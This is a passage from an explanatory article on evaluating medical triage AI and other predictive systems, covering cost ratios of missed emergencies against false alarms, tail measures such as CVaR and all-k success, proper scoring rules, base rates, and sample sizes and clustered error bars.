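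When an evaluator counts a missed emergency as some multiple of an unnecessary visit, it is useful to check that ratio by also scoring a trivial policy. Yamin and colleagues scored ChatGPT Health on a yes-or-no decision about emergency care. It missed 33 of 64 emergencies and unnecessarily sent about 50 of the other 512 patients to the emergency department. Sending everyone would have missed nobody and produced 512 unnecessary visits. That policy would score better than ChatGPT Health if a missed emergency counted more than about 14 times as much as an unnecessary visit. With the same error rates but only 2% emergencies, it would score better only above a ratio of about 86. An evaluator who picks a ratio of 20 on a test with as many emergencies as this one may therefore be using a score that a system could improve by sending everyone to the emergency department.

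### Who should choose the ratio?

Average accuracy doesn't avoid the choice, because it sets all costs equal. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, point out that this rarely fits a real decision. A model that makes recommendations can't avoid the choice either. In standard decision theory, a patient should go to the emergency department if the probability of an emergency exceeds

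cost of an unnecessary visit / (cost of an unnecessary visit + cost of a missed emergency)

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Yamin and colleagues used the formula in reverse, working out each model's implicit ratio from its stated probabilities and its recommendations. When the prompt didn't specify a ratio, the implicit ratios varied widely between models, and also between reasoning settings of the same model. When the prompt did specify one, GPT-5.4 followed it closely, while Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved toward it but fell short.

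By the same reasoning, we can infer people's priorities from the risk at which they would act, without asking them to compare harms. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A threshold of 5% would imply that he considers it 19 times as bad. Decision curve analysis scores a test at every plausible threshold, so readers can find the result for their own.

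People differ widely in how many false alarms they would accept to find one more cancer. Boone, Mallett and colleagues asked 72 patients and 50 healthcare professionals to choose between two versions of a scan for bowel cancer (*Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, 2013). One version found one more cancer per 5,000 people but caused more false alarms. The median professional accepted up to 1,250 additional false alarms for that one cancer. The median patient accepted 4,250, the most on offer, and 27 patients preferred this version however many false alarms it caused. For polyps, which are much less dangerous, the medians were 6 for professionals and 22 for patients.

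Yamin and colleagues conclude that no ratio is right for everyone, because a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent can reasonably want different things. Developers sometimes choose a ratio on technical grounds. For example, *CRS-Triage* (2026) tested several ratios for training a triage model and recommends 3 as a practical compromise between predictive performance and the two kinds of error. That is a sensible engineering choice, but it is little evidence of what patients would accept. The people affected by the errors have the best claim to set the ratio, including patients who wait longer because of other people's false alarms. Test designers can leave the choice to them by publishing under-triage and over-triage separately for each level, along with the ratio at which the ranking of the systems changes.

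Professional bodies sometimes set limits instead of a ratio. According to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*, the American College of Surgeons recommends at most 5% under-triage of injured patients and considers over-triage of up to 35% potentially acceptable, while the Dutch Health Care Institute recommends at most 10% under-triage. No region-wide trauma system currently meets these limits on under-triage while keeping over-triage acceptable. A limit should also specify which cases the denominator includes. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 9.0% of all clear cases but 51.6% of emergencies.

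### The mean of the worst losses

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, measures how bad the worst outcomes are without first dividing the cases into groups. It is the mean loss over the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. The tail here means the largest losses, whatever kind of case they come from.

Suppose one system makes an error with a loss of 1 unit in 20% of cases, and another makes an error with a loss of 20 units in 1% of cases. Both have a mean loss of 0.2, but over the worst 1% of cases, the first system's mean loss is 1 and the second's is 20. The second system has the higher average accuracy, at 99% compared with 80%.

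CVaR adds nothing when every answer is simply right or wrong. If a system gets 5% of cases wrong, the worst 10% of cases consist of all the errors plus an equal number of correct answers, so the mean loss over them is 0.5. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, give the general formula for a worst share α:

CVaR = error rate / α, up to a maximum of 1

This figure therefore ranks systems in the same order as accuracy does, except that all systems with an error rate above α tie at 1. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) also proves the equivalence. ChatGPT Health got 34% of clear cases wrong, so its right-or-wrong CVaR over the worst 10% is 1, the same as for a system that got everything wrong.

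The measure becomes informative again if different errors have different losses. If each under-triage has a loss of 20 and each over-triage a loss of 1, the worst 10% of ChatGPT Health's answers are the 43 under-triages and five over-triages, with a mean loss of 18.0.

CVaR also becomes informative if the evaluator runs each input several times and averages the loss for that input before computing it. Zhai and colleagues compare two systems that are both 90% accurate. The first always gives the same answer to the same input, so it fails on one input in ten every time, and its CVaR over the worst 10% is 1. The second picks at random among five models, at least four of which are right on any given input. It therefore fails on any given input at most one time in five, and its CVaR is 0.2. The second system makes as many errors in total but spreads them across more inputs.

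A similar calculation is possible for the triage data if the 32 answers to each scenario are treated as repeated runs. Of the 15 clear-case scenarios, the three with the highest error rates were rectal bleeding (31 of 32 answers wrong), asthma (28) and sudden facial weakness (22). The mean error rate for this worst fifth is 84%. With error weights of 20 and 1, the worst three by mean loss are asthma, a low platelet count and ketoacidosis, which average a loss of 8.3 per answer. Only asthma is on both lists, so the choice of loss also determines which cases count as the tail.

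CVaR still doesn't show what the worst cases have in common. A reader who sees only the 8.3 can't tell that most of it comes from one asthma patient. The analyst also has to choose what share of cases counts as the worst, and a small share may leave only a handful to average.

### Success on every attempt

An evaluator has to run each task several times to find a model's rare outputs. One way to summarize these runs is all-k success, the share of tasks on which the system succeeds in all k attempts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed this measure, which it called pass^k, for agents that handle customer service requests. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than 25% of the retail tasks.

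Two agents with the same average can differ greatly in how often they pass all eight of eight attempts at a task. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task and its attempts are independent, it passes all eight about 17% of the time (0.8⁸). An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails the rest passes all eight attempts on 80% of tasks. Many benchmarks instead report pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. With eight attempts, the first agent scores almost 100% and the second scores 80%, so the ranking is reversed. Pass@k is the right measure when someone can check the answers and keep a good one, as with a program that has to pass tests.

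Recent agents still score much lower when they have to succeed every time. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), where agents carry out doctors' tasks in electronic health records, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 46.3% of single attempts but completed only 28.0% of tasks on all three attempts. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, the second figure would have been about 10%, so many of its failures fall on the same tasks. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, scores were two to three times as high when one success in three attempts was enough as when all three attempts had to succeed.

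*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents make the right decisions in multi-stage data analysis, including whether to carry on, change course or stop. On the tasks where the agent should stop, GPT-6 Astra's score for passing all three attempts equalled its score for passing at least one, so it either always passed a task or always failed it. On the tasks where the agent should change course, 11 of the 13 agents tested passed no task on all three attempts, and the best agent passed only 11% of the tasks on all three.

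A low all-k score can mean that the system never manages a task or that it manages it most of the time. The single-attempt success rate for each task shows which is the case, although a few runs give only a rough estimate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that zero observed successes don't imply a zero chance of success. An agent with a 20% chance of success will fail three times in a row about half the time.

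All-k success can also hide changes between versions of an agent. If a new version fixes ten tasks and breaks ten others, the score stays the same. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore compares results task by task.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency separately from accuracy. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. Consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task. It is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task scores only 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models and improved much less than accuracy over the two years. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, but a consistent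 model isn't necessarily accurate, since an agent that fails every task every time also gets a perfect score. The researchers left safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

For graded scores, the equivalent of all-k success is the worst-of-k score, the expected lowest score among k answers to the same question. Suppose four answers score 90, 90, 90 and 10, for a mean of 70. Half of the possible pairs include the bad answer, so the worst-of-2 score is 50. The worst-of-4 score is 10.

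OpenAI's HealthBench uses this measure on 5,000 conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance was a third lower, even though leading models had doubled their average scores within a year. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) applied worst-of-k to ten answers for each of 60 cases. At k = 10, the score of MedGPT, a specialised medical model, fell by about a third, while those of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B fell by two thirds. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so these figures are more useful for showing what the measure can reveal than for judging current models.

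All-k success and worst-of-k never improve as k increases, so readers can't interpret either figure unless the evaluator states k. These measures matter most when a company runs the same kind of request thousands of times and needs the result to be right each time. A patient who asks once faces the single-attempt error rate. Repetition alone won't reveal that a system gives the same wrong advice every time.

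### Guaranteed limits on the loss

All these figures are estimates from a sample of cases, and a company that promises a limit on losses needs more than an estimate. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method of the same name that gives an upper bound, at a stated confidence level, on a chosen quantile of the loss. The 90% quantile, for example, is the loss that 90% of cases don't exceed.

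The simplest version uses only a sorted list of losses. Among 100 independent test cases, about ten should have losses above the true 90% quantile, and the chance that fewer than five do is only about 2%. The fifth-largest loss is therefore at least as large as the true quantile with about 98% confidence. This holds for any loss distribution and any model.

Snell and colleagues extend this idea to the whole distribution:

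1. They rank the losses on a set of test cases.
2. For every rank, they calculate the smallest share of all cases that could plausibly have a loss that low or lower, choosing the limits so that all of them hold at once with the required confidence.
3. They turn these limits into upper bounds on the quantiles, and from those they derive bounds on the mean, on CVaR and on other measures.

A developer can calculate such bounds for several versions of a system and choose the version with the lowest bound, provided each bound uses a stricter confidence level to account for the number of versions compared. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) uses this method to choose among prompts for a language model.

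*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) notes that the original bounds often overestimate the risk, so a developer may reject a system that is safe enough. The paper offers a tighter alternative. The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the test cases.

A quantile doesn't reflect how large the losses beyond it are, which matters more for triage. A bound on the 90% quantile doesn't limit losses in the other 10% of cases. If emergencies make up 2% of cases, a system could miss every one of them and still meet the bound. A bound on CVaR would include those losses, and so would a separate bound for emergencies. With right-or-wrong scoring, a quantile is even less informative than CVaR because it can only be 0 or 1. At a 5% error rate, the 90% quantile is 0 and the 96% quantile is 1.

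### Training for the worst group

Developers can also use these measures as training targets. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains a model to minimise the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, rather than the average loss over all examples. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested it on three tasks where a misleading clue gives the right answer for most examples. In one, the model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. In another, very few of the blond people in a set of celebrity photographs were men.

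At first the method helped on only one of the three tasks. The networks were large enough to memorise nearly every training example, so even the worst group's training loss was close to zero, which left the method little to correct. The method worked when the researchers stopped training early, before the networks had memorised the data. The table compares the early-stopped method with standard training run to the end.

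| Task | Average accuracy: standard | Average accuracy: group DRO | Worst group: standard | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 97.3% | 93.2% | 60.0% | 86.0% |
| Blond or dark hair | 94.8% | 91.8% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 82.5% | 81.4% | 65.7% | 77.7% |

Accuracy on the worst group rose by 12 to 47 points, while average accuracy fell by 1 to 4. Average accuracy was at most about 3 points lower than with standard training that also stopped early. These models were small by today's standards, so the exact trade-off may not carry over to a large language model.

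Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and its results depend on the quality of those labels and of the reference answers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that if one group has much noisier answers than the others, the model may memorise the noise, because that group's loss stays high whatever the model learns. A triage developer who used the method and treated all errors as equally serious could run into a related problem. If the model started with ChatGPT Health's pattern of errors, training would concentrate on the mild complaints, including the rectal bleeding scenario with its debatable reference answer, before the missed emergencies.

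## When does grouping results by outcome mislead?

Reporting emergencies separately reveals failures that an average hides, but a system that sends everyone to the emergency department gets 100% of emergencies right. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, calculated that such a system would be 50% accurate on their test, where 25 of the 50 cases needed emergency care.

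The six chatbots they tested did much better. Each caught at least 93% of emergencies and raised false alarms for at most 4% of the other cases. But comparing the chatbots on emergencies alone would still have been one-sided. GPT-5.6 Sol caught every emergency, while Claude Opus 4.8 missed the emergency in 5 of 75 answers. On the other cases, Claude raised no false alarms and GPT-5.6 Sol raised 3 in 75 answers.

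In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, three models identified every urgent case. For patients on combined therapy, they also tended to recommend immediate or same-day assessment for milder complaints, such as a single episode of vomiting, when the reference answer was review within 24 hours. Some of their success on urgent cases may therefore come from general caution.

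### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) points out that if people judge forecasts only after a disaster, always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy. An honest forecaster then has to choose between accuracy and reputation. Economists and earthquake scientists have both been judged this way. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press celebrated the few economists who had predicted it. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later.

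They showed the effect by simulating 10,000 outcomes with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A third of the variation was predictable. An informed forecaster knew and reported the predictable part, an uninformed one always forecast 0, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to the informed forecast.

| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.64 | 1.35 |
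| Uninformed | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. When the outcome is 2, the informed forecast averages 0.67, or 1.33 too low, because of the shrinkage towards the mean described earlier. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is only 1.17 too high.

The dilemma weakens as outcomes become more predictable. When Lerch and colleagues made most of the variation predictable, the informed forecaster also scored best on the highest outcomes. This limits how far the objection applies to the ChatGPT Health study, whose reference answers came from guidelines and didn't depend on what later happened to a patient. The objection applies somewhat to the symptom-only versions, which kept the same reference answers without the laboratory results that supported them. It would apply much more strongly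 to a test that counted a case as an emergency only if the patient ended up in hospital within a week.

### Grouping by outcome and grouping by prediction

Even a perfect forecast can look biased if an evaluator groups the results by what happened. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains this with a supermarket that forecasts the average daily sales of each product. Any product with some chance of selling has a forecast above zero, so the forecast was too high for every such product that sold nothing that day. The day's best-sellers include many products that happened to sell more than usual, so their forecasts were mostly too low. Tichy's remedy is to group by forecast instead, for example by taking all the products with a forecast of about ten sales and checking whether they sold about ten on average.

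The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose a model gives 900 patients a 1% chance of an emergency and 100 patients a 50% chance, and 9 patients in the first group and 50 in the second have one. The model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that emergencies happen as often as it predicts. But the 59 patients who had emergencies had an average predicted risk of 43%, so an evaluator who looked only at them might conclude that the model underestimates danger. The other 941 patients had an average predicted risk of 3.6%, which could suggest that it exaggerates danger.

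Sensitivity, the share of real emergencies caught, groups cases by outcome, while positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real, groups them by prediction. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider predictive values more relevant in the clinic because a doctor or patient knows the model's prediction but not yet the outcome.

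The supplementary tables of Ramaswamy and colleagues contain enough detail to group ChatGPT Health's answers to clear cases both ways for the two ends of the scale:

| Level | Correct, among patients who belonged there | Correct, among answers that recommended it |
|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 35% | 82–85% |
| D: emergency department | 48% | about 47% |

The figure for level A is a range because the tables don't give the exact recommendation in two answers. When the results are grouped by outcome, the system looks worst on mild complaints. Grouping them by prediction shows that its advice to stay at home was usually right, even though most patients who could have stayed at home received different advice.

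Grouping by prediction also has a weakness, because the results depend on the mix of cases. Emergencies made up 13% of the clear cases. With the earlier invented mix of 2% emergencies and 10% mild complaints, and the same error rates at each level, only about 10% of recommendations to go to the emergency department would be correct, and advice to stay at home would be correct about half the time. Accuracy by true level would not change. A test with an artificial mix can therefore estimate sensitivity directly, but its predictive values need adjusting to the mix in actual use.

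### How many false alarms is a caught emergency worth?

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 20 have an emergency. System A catches 50% of the emergencies and raises false alarms for 2% of the other users. System B catches 95% and raises false alarms for 15%. The table compares them with two trivial policies.

| Policy | Emergencies caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Share of alarms that are real |
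|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send nobody | 0 | 0 | 98% | – |
| System A | 10 | about 20 | 97% | 34% |
| System B | 19 | 147 | 85% | 11% |
| Send everyone | 20 | 980 | 2% | 2% |

Ranking the policies by accuracy gives the opposite order to ranking them by emergencies caught, and neither ranking alone is a good way to choose one. System B catches 9 more emergencies than System A and raises about 127 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. Sending nobody is best if a miss is less than about twice as bad as a false alarm, and sending everyone is best only if a miss is more than 833 times as bad.

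These limits depend on how common emergencies are. If 100 of the 1,000 users had an emergency, System B would catch 45 more emergencies than System A but raise 117 more false alarms. It would then be better whenever a missed emergency is more than 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Developers who tune a system on a test with many emergencies may therefore end up with one that raises too many false alarms in ordinary use.

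Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit, which combines catches and false alarms. If doctors act on any risk above a threshold t, then

net benefit = (true alarms − false alarms × t/(1 − t)) / number of patients

At a threshold of 10%, where catching one emergency is worth nine false alarms, System A has a net benefit of 7.8 caught emergencies per 1,000 users and System B has 2.7. At 5%, where catching one is worth 19 false alarms, System A has 9.0 and System B has 11.3. Sending everyone has a negative net benefit at both thresholds, so it is worse than sending nobody.

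Comparing a model with trivial policies can make its results look less impressive. The paper's example is ADNEX, an older model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, tested on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. At a threshold of 10%, it flagged 414 of the cancers, or 95%, along with 164 benign tumours. Its net benefit was 0.44 per woman. Performing advanced surgery on everyone would have scored 0.43, because nearly half the women had cancer.

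The comparison between Systems A and B also mixes how well each system distinguishes emergencies from other cases with how readily it raises the alarm. Suppose each system scores patients for urgency, and the scores of emergencies and other cases follow normal distributions with equal spread. If System B's cut-off were raised until its false-alarm rate fell to 2%, it would still catch about 73% of emergencies, compared with System A's 50%. System B is therefore better at distinguishing emergencies, and it also raises the alarm more readily. An evaluator who has only each system's final recommendations can't make this adjustment.

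### Scores that stress the extremes without rewarding exaggeration

Statisticians use proper scoring rules to evaluate systems that state probabilities. A rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The Brier score, used earlier for heat records, is one example.

Simply giving extreme outcomes more weight makes the score improper, which here means that a model can improve its score by exaggerating their probability. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of an emergency. If the evaluator counts only the cases that turn out to be emergencies, the model gets its best score by reporting 100%. If emergencies count nine times as much as other cases, it gets its best score by reporting 50%.

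Threshold-weighted scores avoid this by choosing which questions to ask about every case, instead of choosing cases by how they turned out. To stress extreme heat, for example, an evaluator asks for the probability that the temperature will exceed 40°C, 41°C, 42°C and so on. The forecaster has to answer these questions for every day, including the cool ones. For a threshold t, the most widely used version, the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, is

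score = ∫ (p(z) − o(z))² dz, for all z above t

Here p(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will exceed z, and o(z) is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The formula adds up the Brier scores for every level above the threshold, and lower is better. If the true chance of exceeding a level is 10%, a forecaster who says 10% has an expected Brier score of 0.09 at that level, compared with 0.90 for one who says 100%.

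In the simulation of Lerch and colleagues, this score ranked the extremist last again. With a threshold at the start of the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored 0.575, the informed forecaster 0.018 and the uninformed one 0.019. The last two scores are so close that it would take many cases to tell those forecasters apart. In several further simulations, weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at detecting which of two forecasts was correct. Weighted scores are mainly useful for expressing which outcomes matter, and they don't make up for a shortage of extreme cases.

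Forecasters already use these scores. According to *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025), a threshold-weighted error measure showed that meteorologists predicted temperature extremes better than automated guidance did. Developers can also train models on such scores, but *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) describes a trade-off between accuracy on common outcomes and on high-impact events, and therefore combines weighted and unweighted scores.

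A proper score can still weigh errors differently from the people who rely on the forecast. Biegert and colleagues used a threshold-weighted squared error for weather models that issue a single value. Suppose the record is 40°C. A forecast of 39°C on a day that reaches 41°C gets a penalty of 1, while a forecast of 41°C on a day that reaches 39°C gets a penalty of 3. This ratio reflects the mathematics of squared error, not the harm heat causes. False alarms made up 65–86% of the total penalty for ECMWF's physics-based model, depending on the type of record, while misses made up most of the penalty for the AI models in nearly every case. City officials who fear an unannounced heatwave more than a false alarm could reasonably reject the score's ranking of the models.

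A chatbot that names only a level of urgency can't be scored this way because it gives no probabilities. Cost-weighted error over all cases can be used instead, and it also penalizes sending everyone to the emergency department.

### Base rates and comparisons between groups

Differences in base rates can make a system look better for one group than for another. Suppose a skin-cancer classifier catches 60% of malignant lesions and correctly clears 95% of benign ones in every group. Its accuracy is 94.3% in a group where 2% of lesions are malignant, but 88% in a group where 20% are. Accuracy is lower in the second group only because more of its lesions are malignant, and the classifier misclassifies malignant lesions more often than benign ones.

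Sutariya and Petersen (2025) found something similar in real images. Their paper, *meval*, introduces software for comparing a model's performance across groups of patients. They trained a classifier on a public collection of skin-lesion photographs and compared subgroups, including lesions on different parts of the body. Accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, apparently mainly because their base rates differed. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, did not differ significantly. This doesn't show that the classifier worked equally well on every subgroup, because real differences can go undetected in small subgroups.

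Sutariya and Petersen's other case study shows why AUROC isn't enough either. They checked a chest X-ray model's specificity for one of its labels, "no finding". This is the share of patients with an abnormal X-ray whom the model did not wrongly label "no finding". Specificity differed significantly between racial groups, but AUROC did not. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, but the same cut-off led to different error rates. The gap matters despite the similar AUROCs, because a good ranking doesn't help a patient whose disease is overlooked. The similarity suggests that the developers should examine the cut-off first.

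In an extreme example from Van Calster and colleagues, dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would keep the patients in the same order, so the AUROC would not change. But even women at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

False positive rates depend on how many people fall close to the cut-off, though not directly on the base rate. This was central to an older dispute over COMPAS, a tool US courts used to predict reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) fitted a new model to the same data from Broward County, Florida, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were later arrested for a violent offence. The new model's false positive rate was also much higher for Black defendants, even though its AUROC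 was similar for both groups (0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants). When a group has a higher average risk, more of its members usually fall above a fixed cut-off, including people who would not have reoffended.

The paper also showed that equal false positive rates can result from worse predictions. Blurring the distinction between low-risk and high-risk Black defendants lowered their false positive rate to match that of white defendants, but also reduced the AUROC to 0.57, barely better than chance. These results don't settle whether COMPAS was fair, because arrests are an imperfect record of crime and police don't watch every neighbourhood equally.

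A triage system's false-alarm rate can also fall without the system getting any better. If another 1,000 people asked System B about mosquito bites and it correctly told them all to stay at home, its false-alarm rate would drop from 15% to 7.4%, even though it would still have sent the same 147 people to the emergency department unnecessarily.

### Figures that belong together

Reporting both kinds of error can sometimes show which model is better, even without agreement on how serious each kind is. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of answers and over-triaged 5.3%. The rates were 9.3% and 6.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 13.3% and 7.3% for Grok 4.1. ChatGPT-5.5 made fewer errors of both kinds, so it ranks first however the two are weighted, although the differences in over-triage could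 easily be due to chance.

Van Calster and colleagues accept sensitivity with specificity, or positive with negative predictive value, as additions to a core set: AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome. For a triage system, these pairs guard against the errors described above:

| Figure | Report it with | What it can hide alone |
|---|---|---|
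| Share of emergencies caught | Share of other cases sent to the emergency department | A system that sends everyone |
| Share of alarms that are real | Base rate in the test and in expected use | A test with unusually many emergencies |
| Accuracy in each group | Base rate in each group | Differences caused only by the mix of cases |
| AUROC | Sensitivity and false-alarm rate at the actual cut-off | A badly placed cut-off |
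| Error when the extreme happened | A proper score over all cases | A forecaster who always predicts the extreme |

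## How many cases does a tail estimate need?

Separate figures for emergencies are useful only if the test contains enough of them, and a test that is large overall may contain very few. When answers are simply right or wrong, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy and n is the number of independent cases. At 50% accuracy, a margin of five points requires about 385 cases. If emergencies make up 2% of messages, an evaluator who draws messages at random needs about 19,000 of them to get that many emergencies. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 20, for a margin of 22 points.

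Fewer cases are enough when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. At 90%, about 139 cases give a five-point margin. But evaluators don't know the accuracy before they run the test, so they usually plan for 50%, which needs the most cases.

Detecting a small difference between two systems also takes many cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated that under plausible assumptions, a test that gives both systems the same questions needs about 1,000 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. In another example, a test of 198 questions with one answer each could reliably detect only differences of 13.2 points or more. Asking each question ten times lowered the threshold to 7.5 points. Few tests have 198 emergencies, so a claim that one system handles emergencies a few points better than another usually needs more evidence than a single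 test provides.

### Sampling each stratum on purpose

An evaluator can avoid collecting 19,000 messages by deciding in advance how many cases to take from each stratum. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. The sample then contains far more emergencies than real traffic does, so the evaluator has to weight each stratum's accuracy by its real share to estimate the average. With the shares wₖ and accuracies aₖ from the first section, and nₖ test cases in stratum k, the margin for the reweighted average is

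margin = 1.96 × √(w₁²a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + … + wₙ²aₙ(1 − aₙ)/nₙ)

Suppose a system is 50% accurate on emergencies, which make up 2% of messages, and 90% accurate on everything else. Its true average accuracy is 89.2%. The table compares two ways of choosing 1,000 test cases.

| | Drawn at random | 400 emergencies, 600 others |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies in the test | about 20 | 400 |
| Margin for emergencies | 22 points | 5 points |
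| Margin for the average | 1.9 points | 2.4 points |

The stratified test measures accuracy on emergencies more than four times as precisely, and measures average accuracy only slightly less precisely. Without reweighting, its average would be 74%, which is not the accuracy that any real group of users would see.

Sutariya and Petersen sampled in this way for their chest X-ray study. They drew 35 positive images for each of 11 labels in each of five racial groups, or all the available images if there were fewer. The model's average AUROC was 0.79 on this test set and 0.84 on a randomly chosen validation set. They had expected a drop because they built the test set to be diverse and difficult. The design ensured that every group was represented, but it did not ensure that each estimate was precise, since 35 cases give a margin of error of about 13 points at 80% accuracy.

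To find the emergencies, a simple filter can flag likely ones for physicians to review, but the physicians should also review a random sample of the messages it didn't flag. Otherwise the test will leave out the emergencies that the filter misses, which are probably the least obvious ones. The shares used for reweighting have to come from actual use and need updating when the mix of users changes.

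### Error bars for small strata

The margin formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a nearly normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often.

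If a system gets 19 of 20 emergencies right, the formula gives an interval from 85% to 105%. If it gets all 20 right, the interval has no width, as if the system could never fail. The Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, gives a more sensible 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20. A simple Bayesian calculation that initially treats every accuracy as equally likely gives almost the same range. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either method for independent questions. Miller had recommended the central limit theorem for evaluations with many questions, so their recommendations conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. But a stratum's error bar depends on the number of cases in that stratum, and a benchmark with thousands of questions can still have strata with only a few dozen.

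### Sixteen answers about one patient

All these formulas assume that the cases are independent, but many test sets contain clusters of related questions, such as several questions about the same reading passage. For a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the score's standard error, the typical size of its random error, was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 if the questions were treated as independent. The test was therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions, a number called its effective sample size.

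Survey statisticians predict the loss with a quantity called the design effect:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of answers in each cluster. The intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different clusters, and 1 if they are always the same.

ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 33 of 64 answers. If these answers were independent, the Wilson interval for the miss rate would run from about 40% to 63%. But they came from four vignettes, each tested under 16 conditions, with miss rates of 81%, 94%, 31% and 0%. These rates differ far more than condition-to-condition noise would explain. The vignettes also describe only two patients, so an evaluator could reasonably treat the patients as the independent units.

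| What counts as independent | Number | Standard error | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 64 | 6 points | 40% to 63% | 64 |
| Vignettes | 4 | 22 points | 0% to 100% | about 5 |
| Patients | 2 | 36 points | 0% to 100% | about 2 |

The four miss rates for the vignettes average 51.6%, with a standard deviation of 43.7 points. Dividing that deviation by the square root of four gives a standard error of 21.9 points. With only four values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18 instead of 1.96, so the margin is about 70 points and the interval covers the whole scale. Miller's formula for clustered standard errors gives 19 points, which with the usual 1.96 produces an interval from 14% to 89%. That is probably too narrow, since Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also fail when data are scarce.

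More conditions would hardly have helped. A standard error of 22 points corresponds to a ρ of about 0.75, and at that value four vignettes give at most as much information as 5.3 independent cases, however many answers each one gets. To measure the miss rate to within five points, the team would have needed about 385 unrelated emergency vignettes with one answer each, or 295 with 16 answers each. The second plan uses 90 fewer vignettes but takes 4,720 answers instead of 385.

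Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the design effect on two AI benchmarks. One consists of school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing the names and numbers. A small mathematics model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across random selections of 100 problems, each from a different template. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, with ten problems from each, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points. Intervals that treated the problems as independent stayed the same width, so they contained the true score only about half the time on the ten-template tests.

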